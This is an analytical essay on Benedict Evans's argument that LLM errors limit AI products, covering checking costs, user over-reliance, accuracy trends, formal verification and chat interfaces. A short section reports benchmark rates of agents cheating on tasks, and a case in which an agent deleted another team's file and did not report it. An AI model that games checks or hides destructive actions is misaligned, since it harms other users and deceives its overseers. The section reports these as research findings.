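# Benedict Evans on building AI products and the problem of LLM error rates

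## Which tasks does Benedict Evans think language models suit?

Benedict Evans is a technology analyst who has written since 2023 about a problem with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Their answers are probably right, but nobody can guarantee that any particular answer is. An LLM learns from a large amount of text to produce likely continuations, and people use it to answer questions, write and code. Evans approaches the subject as an analyst of products and companies. He began in investment banking, covering telecoms, and then worked as an independent analyst of the mobile industry, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He was at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2014 to 2020 and is now independent again. His weekly email, Benedict's Newsletter, has close to 200,000 subscribers.

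### Probable answers

Evans starts by distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic software. A deterministic system follows fixed rules and returns the same output for the same input, as a database does when a bank clerk looks up a balance. A probabilistic system, as he uses the term, gives a likely answer without guaranteeing that it is right. *Unbundling AI* (October 2023) traces the difference to how people build the two. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could report cricket scores only because someone at Amazon had built a cricket-scores module, and every other kind of answer needed its own handmade module. An LLM needs no such modules, because training extracts the patterns from a huge sample of text. It can therefore attempt any question, but its answers are only probably right, since good and bad answers come out of the same statistics.

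In *Building AI products* (June 2024), Evans wrote that LLMs excel at showing what a good answer to a question "would probably look like". Sometimes something that looks like a good answer is enough. He suggested that the same output from the same prompt could be a good or a bad result, depending on why the user wanted it.

Evans's clearest example is his own biography. In 2023 he showed two ChatGPT answers about his life, which gave the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs for someone like him. He thought this might be perfect for a novelist inventing a character, but useless to a person who wants to know where Benedict Evans went to university. Such a draft is also a great help to Evans himself when somebody asks him for a long biography and he doesn't want to spend half an hour on it, because he knows his own life and can correct the mistakes as he reads. The usefulness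 of the same text depends on whether mistakes matter to the user and whether the user can spot them.

This makes two kinds of task suitable, for different reasons. The first kind has no single right answer. A list of marketing ideas or a few hundred words of copy can be better or worse, but there may be nothing in it to be wrong about. Better models produce better work on these tasks, which Evans illustrated in *Are better models better?* (January 2025) by running one prompt through four successive versions of the image generator Midjourney. Each result was plainly better than the last.

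Other tasks do have wrong answers, but the user can easily spot them or test for them. The person who asked for a draft email will see any mistake and fix it, and a programmer can run code to check for bugs. Evans thought this explained why software development and marketing were the two fields where generative AI had found clear early demand. Marketing copy often has no wrong answer, and the company selling the product will notice a false claim about it.

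Evans compares language models to "infinite interns", a phrase he first used for the machine learning of the 2010s. A manager with 100 interns can delegate a lot of work. Some of it will be done badly, and the manager has to check all of it, but this is still better than doing everything alone. The comparison assumes that checking an intern's work takes less time than doing it. For some work, checking takes at least as long, so the interns save no time.

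Evans describes the unfavourable case as a question with answers that can be "definitely wrong in important ways", asked by someone who is not an expert and would have to repeat all the work to check the reply. He wrote in January 2025 that he could not use an LLM at all for such tasks. This depends partly on the user, since a historian who already knows the figures could use the same answer that Evans has to discard.

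### The elevator-operator test

Evans's example of the research he does quite often and would like to automate was finding out how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The Census Bureau collected and published the number, 21,982, which appears on page 17 of a PDF.

Evans asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, the question and gave it more help at each step. With no help, it gave a specific but wrong figure and no source. When he pointed it towards the primary source, it gave a different wrong figure and a list of links to the census, the first of which led to the correct PDF. He then gave it the PDF itself, and the answer was still wrong. He explained where in the PDF to look, and then asked it to browse the web, but neither step produced the right answer.

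The wrong number bothered Evans less than having no way to know that it was wrong "without doing all the work myself anyway". Another prompt or the paid version might have come closer, but an answer that is somewhat more likely to be right is no use to someone who can't tell whether it is. He accepted one criticism of the test, that he was treating an LLM "as though it was SQL", a language for querying databases. He also reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, declined the same question on the ground that it was a precise lookup and Claude would probably make something up. Evans saw this as a strength. He argued that LLMs are bad at telling whether a given answer is wrong but good at telling whether they would probably get a given kind of question wrong.

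OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, so the test shows only what one model did in early 2025. One detail also counts slightly against Evans's interpretation. When GPT-4o supplied the right link, it had found the correct PDF but misread it. A user checking the answer then had to find the row but not the PDF itself, so the amount of work a check repeats depends on what the model supplies with its answer.

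### What checking costs

Evans does no arithmetic on this. A rough formula, with invented figures that are not his, shows what his rule turns on:

time saved = time by hand − checking time − (probability of an error × repair time)

A draft might take 60 minutes to write by hand. If checking the model's version takes 10 minutes, and there is a 50% chance of an error that takes another 10 to fix, the model saves 60 − 10 − (0.5 × 10) = 45 minutes on average. A lookup might take 20 minutes by hand. If the user can only check the model's answer by looking the figure up, checking also takes 20 minutes. Fixing an error takes no extra time, because the user has just found the right figure. As long as the user has to check, the model saves no time on the lookup, even if it is wrong only one time in a thousand.

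The error rate has little effect on either calculation. A model that never made a mistake would raise the saving on the draft from 45 minutes to 50, if the user still checked its work. Halving the checking time would also raise that saving to 50 minutes, and the lookup, which was worthless, would save 10 minutes.

Published measurements also show that checking and redoing a model's work reduces the time it saves. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), compares two claims about GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models were roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. The GDPval paper, which counts the time an expert spends reviewing each output and redoing the failures, puts the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, at between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6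 times even if every output were correct.

The formula also shows how one of Evans's own favourable examples can fail. He lists the draft email among the safe uses, but an email may take so little time to write that there is hardly any to save. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (July 2026) reported on a Dartmouth study in which LLM drafts of doctors' replies to patients often created more editing work than they saved. The drafts were too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), drew on 146,000 conversations from a hospital's messaging system, most of which served as training data. In two of its test sets, the clinicians' own replies averaged 53 and 55 words. A doctor can type 55 words in a couple of minutes, and may need about as long to read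 and trim a draft of several paragraphs. The study compared drafts with what clinicians wrote but did not measure the time spent, so it supports the general argument better than any specific estimate in minutes.

### Do people notice the errors?

When Evans says that a mistake is easy to see, he means that a person who looks will find it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most respondents knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other online sources. These are self-reports, and experiments in which researchers plant errors give less reassuring results.

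Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The first of their three experiments had 359 participants in a laboratory, 238 of whom could consult a chatbot beside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot return either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

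The 79.8% includes some people who would have reached the wrong answer alone, since participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants with the chatbot got 31.5% of puzzles right when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points below the unaided group, and 71.0% when it was set to be right. They were also more confident in their answers than the unaided group (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

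This is awkward for Evans because errors of this sort can be very quick to find. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but adding the two prices then gives 120 cents. By his rule, a task like that suits an LLM because checking the answer takes seconds, but that doesn't help much if people skip the check. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good the underlying model, GPT-4o, was.

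Feedback seems to make more difference than warnings or general awareness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an LLM that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, and the fifth measured how often it could still persuade people. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. When they saw no correct answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. These assistants were instructed to argue for an answer, unlike an ordinary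 chatbot that gets a date wrong, so the rates may not carry over to everyday use, but this objection applies less to the contrast between feedback and no feedback.

It also fits Evans's division of tasks fairly well, and suggests a reason for it that he doesn't give. A programmer who keeps running tests gets the correct verdict within seconds each time, and so learns how far to trust the model. Someone who asks for a census figure may never find out whether it was right. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar adjustment among 577 people given an AI tool for making diagrams, which was set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people observed, the less they used the tool.

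Evans's rule relies on experts because they can see errors that a layman can't. A 2026 randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, offers some support for this. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical LLM from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and together with the model they made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

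Radiologists did far worse in an older experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no LLM was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

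These results may differ partly because checking the output involved different work. One cardiologist noticed that AMIE had mentioned a heart abnormality that the scan report did not, which can be checked by glancing at the report. A mammogram rating is itself a judgement, so checking it requires reading the mammogram again. If that is right, the radiologists were in Evans's unfavourable case even though they were experts.

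"A first draft" is too broad a category, because the same draft can be easy to check for some errors and hard to check for others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can look up every citation in a database, so checking citations is like checking the email in Evans's example. Finding a missing precedent requires doing the research again, as in his example of the elevator operators.

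### The cost of an error that nobody catches

People don't catch every mistake, so whether a task suits a model depends on how much harm an uncaught error does, as well as on the error rate and how long the output takes to check. The formula above leaves out this harm because it counts only the time until the user hands the work over.

Lijo's example shows what a measure of time saved can miss. Two analysts use the same model to draft the same one-page brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careless analyst saves 28 minutes more but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

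The calculation should also subtract the probability that an error slips through, multiplied by the time it takes to deal with later. In the example of the 60-minute draft, assuming for simplicity that the version written by hand has no errors, a checker who catches four errors in five lets one through in 10% of drafts. The measured saving is 46 minutes, so the model is worth using if an uncaught error takes less than 460 minutes to deal with. A checker who catches one error in five, about the rate at which participants in the puzzle experiment overrode the chatbot, lets one through in 40% of drafts. The measured saving rises to 49 minutes because this checker makes fewer repairs, but the model is worth using only if an uncaught error takes less than about two hours to deal with.

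How much checking is worth doing also depends on the harm an error would cause. In Lijo's model, a reader who looks steadily for an error finds it after κ minutes on average, if there is one. Repairing it then takes R minutes, while missing it wastes c minutes later. Each further minute of checking is less likely to find anything, so checking is worth starting only if the probability of an error is above κ / (c − R). If κ is 5, R is 10 and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%, so a draft that is wrong one time in fifty needs checking. If a missed error wastes only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%, and it makes sense to send the same draft unread.

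Evans comes close to this when he writes of answers that are wrong "in important ways", but he considers importance only when describing tasks that don't suit an LLM. It matters just as much for the tasks he approves of. His examples of mistakes that are easy to see and fix include those in a draft email and in a list of ideas for what to cook. A bad idea for dinner spoils one meal. An inaccurate medical detail in a reply to a patient is just as visible on the page, but a doctor working through forty messages may send it anyway.

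## Do better models remove the problem?

Evans addressed the objection that models make fewer mistakes every year in February 2025, after OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. The tool seemed ideal for Evans, who compiles market data for a living. In *The Deep Research problem*, he checked the sample report on OpenAI's product page. The report was about smartphones, a market he knows well.

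### The wrong number for Japan

Evans checked one figure from the report's table of smartphone adoption. Deep Research said the Japanese market was 69% iOS (Apple's system) and 31% Android, citing Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more, and it had not shown 69% for over a year. Statista republishes other people's data. Evans eventually found that its source was the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, whose figures were almost the reverse, at 36% iOS and 63% Android. A Japanese regulator's survey found that 47% of phones in use ran iOS and 53% ran Android.

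Evans thought the request had two parts. "Adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of traffic or share of spending on apps, and no single source is definitive for any of these. Working out which one the user wants, and which source to trust, takes judgement, so Evans calls this part probabilistic. The second part is deterministic, because the user wants one specific number, copied correctly. He thinks LLMs are good at the first part and bad at the second, while ordinary software is the reverse. He thought Deep Research had failed at both here, since it chose sources he would have rejected and then got their numbers wrong.

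Evans then addressed the argument that models keep improving. If the next model gets 85.5% or 91% of the table right instead of 85%, he wrote, "that doesn't help me," because he can't trust a table with any mistakes in it. He said that models that were right 100% of the time would change everything, but that this would be "a binary change in the nature of these systems" and nobody knew whether it was possible.

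Evans had been less strict a month earlier, in January 2025, when he listed several ways the problem might go away. "Understanding" might emerge as models grew, the reasoning in OpenAI's o3 model might lead there, or it might take some unknown breakthrough. Or models might never become perfect but still be right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understood anything. He made no prediction, but wrote that, as far as anyone knew, errors were a fundamental property of the technology and not a gap that a bit more engineering would close. In the February essay, he added that nobody could yet know whether to design products for a model that is sometimes wrong or for one that people can rely on.

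Evans concedes part of the argument by allowing that 99.99% accuracy might be enough. If 91% is no help and 99.99% is enough, extra accuracy starts to help somewhere in between.

### A percentage or a binary?

A probabilistic system can be reliable enough that most people never have to think about its errors, as with computer memory, which occasionally flips a bit at random. A deterministic system can also be wrong in the same way every time. For example, a program that copied Kantar's number for Japan perfectly would have returned 36%, 11 points below the regulator's figure. Kantar's numbers also move by up to 20 points from month to month, which Evans found odd for a measure of phones in use.

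How accurate a model has to be depends partly on how many of its answers must be right together. If errors are independent and each figure is right with probability *a*, a table of *n* figures is wholly right with probability *a*ⁿ. Evans doesn't do this calculation, but for a table of 50 figures it gives:

| Accuracy per figure | Chance that all 50 are right | Wrong figures on average |
|---|---|---|
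| 85% | 0.03% | 7.5 |
| 91% | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 98% | 36% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.005 |

Evans is right about the range he chose, because a model that improves from 85% to 91% accuracy still has almost no chance of producing a perfect table, so he has to check all of it. Going from 98% to 99.9% is a smaller step in percentage points but raises that chance far more. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a column heading gets the whole column wrong. For the same average accuracy, this would mean more perfect tables, but more errors in the imperfect ones.

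Most people also don't need a perfect table. Lijo's threshold for checking a draft was in minutes, but it can also be expressed in money. Checking is worthwhile as long as the probability of an error, multiplied by its cost, is more than the cost of the check. If a check costs 10 dollars and an error costs 1,000 dollars (again, invented figures, not Evans's), checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 1%. A model that improves from 2% errors to 0.5% therefore lets the user go from always checking to not checking at all. If an error costs 100,000 dollars instead, the threshold is 0.01%, which corresponds to Evans's 99.99%.

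The user still has to know the error rate. Someone who checks 300 answers and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all to the same kind of question. A person with a single question about Japan has no such record, and I think this is the best defence of Evans's complaint that he "can't tell".

### Accuracy in 2026

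Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the elevator-operator question on a current model. The closest substitute is WorkerBench, a test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for the mean US wage in 2024 for a series of occupations and told it to use an official source, so the test covers finding and copying a published statistic. The answers differed from the official figures by an average of $101, or 0.1%, and 99.8% of the answers were within 10%.

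Evans would want to know how many answers were exactly right, but OpenAI doesn't give that number. The share within 20% was also 99.8%, so about one answer in 500 was off by more than 20%. If that one answer were off by 50,000 dollars and the other 499 were exact, the average error would be 100 dollars. The results therefore fit a model that nearly always copies the right number and very occasionally gets one badly wrong, although they would also fit a larger number of small errors. This is much better than GPT-4o did on the census, but the task was probably easier, since recent wage statistics are simpler to find than a row in a PDF of the 1980 census.

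The best models can still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants.

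These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, which is a reason for caution with numbers that a model reads off a chart or a scanned page.

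Asking a model the same question again is a simple way to look for errors, but it reveals only those that vary between attempts. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that work with satellite images of changing land, includes three passes over 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 of them, sometimes right on 13 and never right on 20. Those 20 questions accounted for 60 of its 76 wrong answers, or about four fifths. Smaller models were much less consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was right all three times on only 93 questions and gave mixed results on 83.

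### Knowing when not to answer

A model could also become more useful by declining questions it would probably get wrong, as Claude did with the elevator operators. Evans thought LLMs were very good at recognising such questions.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it declines 60 questions, including 40 it would have got wrong, it gives 940 answers, 10 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%, although the model answers no additional questions correctly. The user has to answer the 60 declined questions some other way, but knows which ones they are.

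Models are not obviously as good at this as Evans suggested. Scale AI's May 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, include each model's calibration error, which is roughly the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 38%. The figures were 36% and 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 4% and 80% for Amazon's much weaker Nova Pro. Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its stated confidence, which comes to between 82% and 84% for all three. If that is a fair reading, the better models had smaller calibration errors because they got more answers right, while their stated confidence was nearly the same.

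Newer models have since replaced all three. Evans was talking about kinds of question, whereas calibration also depends on telling one hard question from another. Still, a model with the skill he described should have recognised that the exam's questions were the kind it would probably get wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect errors. They argue mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none, and that this also applies to models that reason or search. As an example, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Their argument supports Evans's view that errors are a property of the technology, but it doesn't imply the same error rate for every kind of question, so models could still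 be very reliable on some kinds.

How often a model declines to answer depends on what its developers reward, as well as on how capable it is. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, so the model should decline.

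### When software does the checking

Evans's more recent work suggests another way to deal with errors. On a slide in *AI eats the world* (2026), Evans wrote that older software could automate anything people could describe in logical steps, and that AI adds anything with enough training data and anything "where verification is scalable". Evans doesn't elaborate on the slide, but verification is most obviously scalable when a program can check each answer at little cost.

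Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is:

(1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Better models still help when a checker misses some wrong answers. If the checker misses 1% of them, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong when the model is wrong half the time, and 8% are wrong when the model is wrong nine times in ten. If the checker misses nothing, a worse model only needs more attempts.

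An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using other software. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says that coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, though he describes both models as incremental improvements.

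In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison writes that he used to have to correct Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. Claude Code had been available for nine months before that changed, which suggests that the new model made most of the difference. This is one programmer's experience, but it is a good counterexample to the argument about 85% and 91%, because a modest improvement made the tool worth using while it was still far from perfect.

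Tests only cover the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and another program checks the proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) considers this one of the best uses of LLMs. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This makes *f* in the formula close to zero.

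Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs in this ordinary deterministic software that had gone unnoticed for years.

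The guarantees cover only 239 test programs that exercise the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory. A program can meet these guarantees and still return the wrong number of elevator operators. Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to become deciding which property to prove.

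Automatic checking might have done part of Evans's work on the Japanese smartphone figure. He asked whether the sources gave 69%, and whether they were right. A program could look for the number in the cited pages, which would have caught the error. It would have much more trouble deciding whether web traffic is a fair measure of adoption, which Evans judged from his knowledge of the market.

### Agents that cheat

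An agent may also find a way to pass an automatic check without doing the task properly, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

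Cheating rates in everyday work may differ, since they depend on how often tasks offer a tempting shortcut. But retrying doesn't remove cheating that the checker can't detect. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% is close to the 1% error rate at which a $10 check for a $1,000 error breaks even, and honest mistakes add to that rate.

One scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) shows why such a failure is hard to catch. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An automatic check that measured only free space would have passed the agent's work.

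## Why does Evans think a chat box is the wrong product?

In June 2024, Evans spent an hour on a buggy online application for an Indian visa. Once he had finished and knew the process, he asked ChatGPT about it, using GPT-4o. Most of the points in the answer were partly or completely wrong. Evans called the test unfair, because LLMs can't reliably answer such questions, but still relevant, because he needed a precise answer and got a wrong one.

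Evans saw two ways to deal with the errors. One is to treat them as a science problem and wait for better models. He expected models to improve, but nobody could tell him by how much, and he thought a model that could answer any question correctly would be one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other way is to treat them as a product problem and design useful mass-market products on the assumption that the model will get things wrong.

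AI people often respond to examples like Evans's by saying "you're holding it wrong", meaning that he asked the wrong kind of question and worded it badly. Evans answered that, judging by 50 years of consumer computing, you don't win users over by making them learn command lines, so the product has to move towards them.

Evans had used "product problem" more broadly in *Unbundling AI*, eight months earlier. He argued that even a correct answer might not be the right way to achieve what the user wants, and that this might be the bigger problem.

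### One fluent answer

When Google shows ten links, the user can see that the answer is probably in one of them. ChatGPT gave Evans a single answer, and he thought its almost perfect prose, which reads the same whether or not the content is right, hid the mistakes. He didn't think footnotes and a "be careful!" at the end solved this. He also cited a Deloitte survey suggesting that people who had used these systems were more likely to be misled by the apparent certainty of the answers.

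The comparison is a little generous to Google. Ten links signal doubt, but the user still has to open and compare the pages, which is the work a chatbot is supposed to save. And an interface can only show doubt that the model can measure. The calibration results for *Humanity's Last Exam* suggest some models were still bad at measuring it in 2026.

Evans also complained that ChatGPT gave no indication that his visa question was a bad one. The same box accepts requests for visa rules and for advertising slogans. He argued that a product that has to attempt everything makes it harder for the model to be right and for the interface to indicate which questions are good. Amelia Wattenberger had made a similar argument in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, which Willison (2023) recommended. She wrote that good tools make it clear how people should use them and, more importantly, how they should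 not.

### If every answer were right

Evans's remaining complaints don't depend on errors. He thinks text or voice may be the wrong interface "even if you were talking to an AGI". He thinks Alexa failed both because its modules were handmade and because asking a question and getting an answer is a narrow way to use a computer. Chatbots also work by question and answer. Willison quotes Evans suggesting in July 2024 that ChatGPT's rapid growth to 100 million users might have been a trap, because a chatbot "looks like product, but it isn't".

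The simplest problem is knowing what to type. Evans compares the empty text box to Excel, where a new user faces an infinite grid that could do anything. Excel now opens with templates, and by 2023 ChatGPT had also begun to offer suggestions. But a template, unlike a suggestion, is a document the user can start working on. Someone who opens a budget template can see what is in it, change a cell and see the total update.

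Users of 2023 chatbots wrote a prompt, pressed a button and waited. If, say, the third paragraph was wrong, they described the change and pressed the button again to see what happened. Evans compared this to playing Battleship. He thought better tools might help, but that the question-and-answer format might be inherent to LLMs and suit only some tasks.

His last complaint is about prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a model responds well. Graphical interfaces spared people from memorising typed commands. Chatbots improve on them by letting people ask for things that nobody has built a button for, but people then have to learn and remember which wordings work, such as beginning with "imagine you're an ambitious VP at an ad agency!" Evans regards this as a return to the command line, and expects people to pay someone to turn the commands into buttons.

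The comparison with a command line only partly fits, because a mistyped command usually produces an error message, while a clumsy prompt still produces an answer, often a decent one. This makes a chatbot much easier to start using but harder to learn from. In *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans’ Latest AI Deck*, the designer Budd (2026) agrees that chat is unlikely to be the final interface for most work, but points out that it is universal and nobody has to learn it.

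Haskell for all's *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) supports Evans on different grounds, arguing that people prefer buttons, sliders and date pickers to writing long prompts, and tables and graphs to reading long replies. That is surely right for someone booking a hotel, who wants a calendar. But someone who needs a plumbing part and doesn't know its name is better off with a text box.

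### Drills and washing machines

*Building AI products* describes three forms a product can take. The general chatbot accepts any question, and has all the problems Evans complains about.

A narrow tool surrounds the model with its own buttons and fields, which keep users to requests that LLMs handle well. The advertising group WPP built an internal dashboard that lets its staff steer models towards a brand's tone of voice or a target demographic. An employee might use such a tool to get 50 ideas for a product, but wouldn't think to ask it about appendicitis.

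The developer can instead hide the model inside a feature, so the user never sees a prompt and may not know that AI is involved. In Evans's example from earlier machine learning, a legal software company might use Google's translation and Amazon's sentiment analysis in a product for law firms, and the lawyers would simply be buying legal software.

Hiding the model can make false certainty worse. A legal program might use an LLM to find the renewal date in a contract and put it in a box marked "renewal date". The lawyer would see only a date, with even less sign of doubt than in a chatbot's paragraph. Hiding the model therefore answers Evans's complaint only if the mistakes are harmless or the software catches them. He seems to have had harmless mistakes in mind, since he asked what people could build where the error rate "doesn't matter".

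Evans argues that it makes sense to split a technology that can attempt anything into tools that each do one thing. An electric motor is also a general-purpose technology, but people buy drills, washing machines and blenders, not a box of motors. Even on PCs and smartphones, which replaced typewriters, calculators and music players, people still use a separate piece of software for each of those functions.

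An LLM can write software, though, whereas a motor can't build a drill. Evans conceded in 2024 that LLMs might break the pattern and do everything themselves, but didn't think they could yet. Models have since become much better at writing programs, and his argument now depends more on how people think about their work. In *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), he wrote that most people are not tool builders. A great divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, not about what great legal software would do. Making the tool is now easy, but someone still has to realise that it's needed and work out what it should do.

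The same essay describes chatbots more favorably, as a new freeform space beside Excel and email where people improvise solutions to tasks that their dedicated software handles badly. Four months earlier, Evans had written on a slide that "Chat is a terrible UX" (user experience) and that general use needs apps.

### Nearly a billion users

Evans answers the objection that ChatGPT is popular by describing its use as "a mile wide and an inch deep". It had over 900 million weekly users by the time of those slides, but only 5% of users were paying. At least 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, according to totals that users reported from OpenAI's year-end promotion.

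In February, Evans (2026) had gone further, writing in *How will OpenAI compete?* that 80% of users came only "a couple of times a week at most". The message count doesn't show this, because someone who asks two questions every day sends 730 messages a year and so counts as a light user. Surveys are better evidence. In May 2025, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, he put daily use at between 5% and 15% of people, with at least twice as many using chatbots weekly. The more recent American surveys in his slides also show fewer people using them daily than weekly.

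The share who pay has grown since. OpenAI now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or about 8%, pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report of December 2026. In February, it had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, together 6% to 7% of its weekly users.

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* uses revenue to measure total use, and concludes that it would be very hard to call adoption slow. OpenAI's annualised revenue was growing about 4.3-fold a year. But only 5% of users pay, so revenue is weak evidence of how the other 95% use the product during the week.

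People may use chatbots lightly because the interface is bad, the answers are unreliable or habits are slow to change. There is some evidence that habits matter. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, even though they are using a chat box, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). But the models may have improved over those six months, and the average may leave out people who gave up.

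Martin Fowler, who writes about software development, blames unreliability. He uses free chatbots partly to understand what most people experience. In October, he wrote in *Fragments* that they are useful most of the time, but that their unreliability undermines much of that usefulness (Fowler, 2026). He doesn't complain about the chat box. If he is right, people would use free chatbots more with models that made fewer mistakes.

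Evans thinks OpenAI is selling advertising partly so that it can afford to give non-paying users its best models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. He doubts that this will work on a light user who can't think of anything to ask this week. He may have a different kind of user in mind from Fowler, who has plenty of questions but can't rely on the answers.

Big Medium's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* agrees with Evans, suggesting that much of the disappointment with AI may come from the wrong interfaces rather than bad models. One way to test this is to change the model and keep the interface. Something close to this happened with Claude Code, which Willison found reliable enough for daily use only after a better model arrived. That suggests the problem was reliability, but programmers already know what they want to ask for. For everyone else, a useful experiment would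 be to give two groups the same model with different interfaces and count how often each group came back.

Light use may also be less of a failure than Evans suggests. He takes his standard from social media, where someone who opens Instagram once a month gets little out of it, but a person who asks a chatbot to explain one confusing letter a week may get a lot. Light use does count against the broader claim that chatbots have already changed how most people use computers. Evans wrote in 2025 that the gap between weekly and daily use might be a time problem or a product problem, and that he didn't think anyone could know whether chatbots would suit only some people and some uses.

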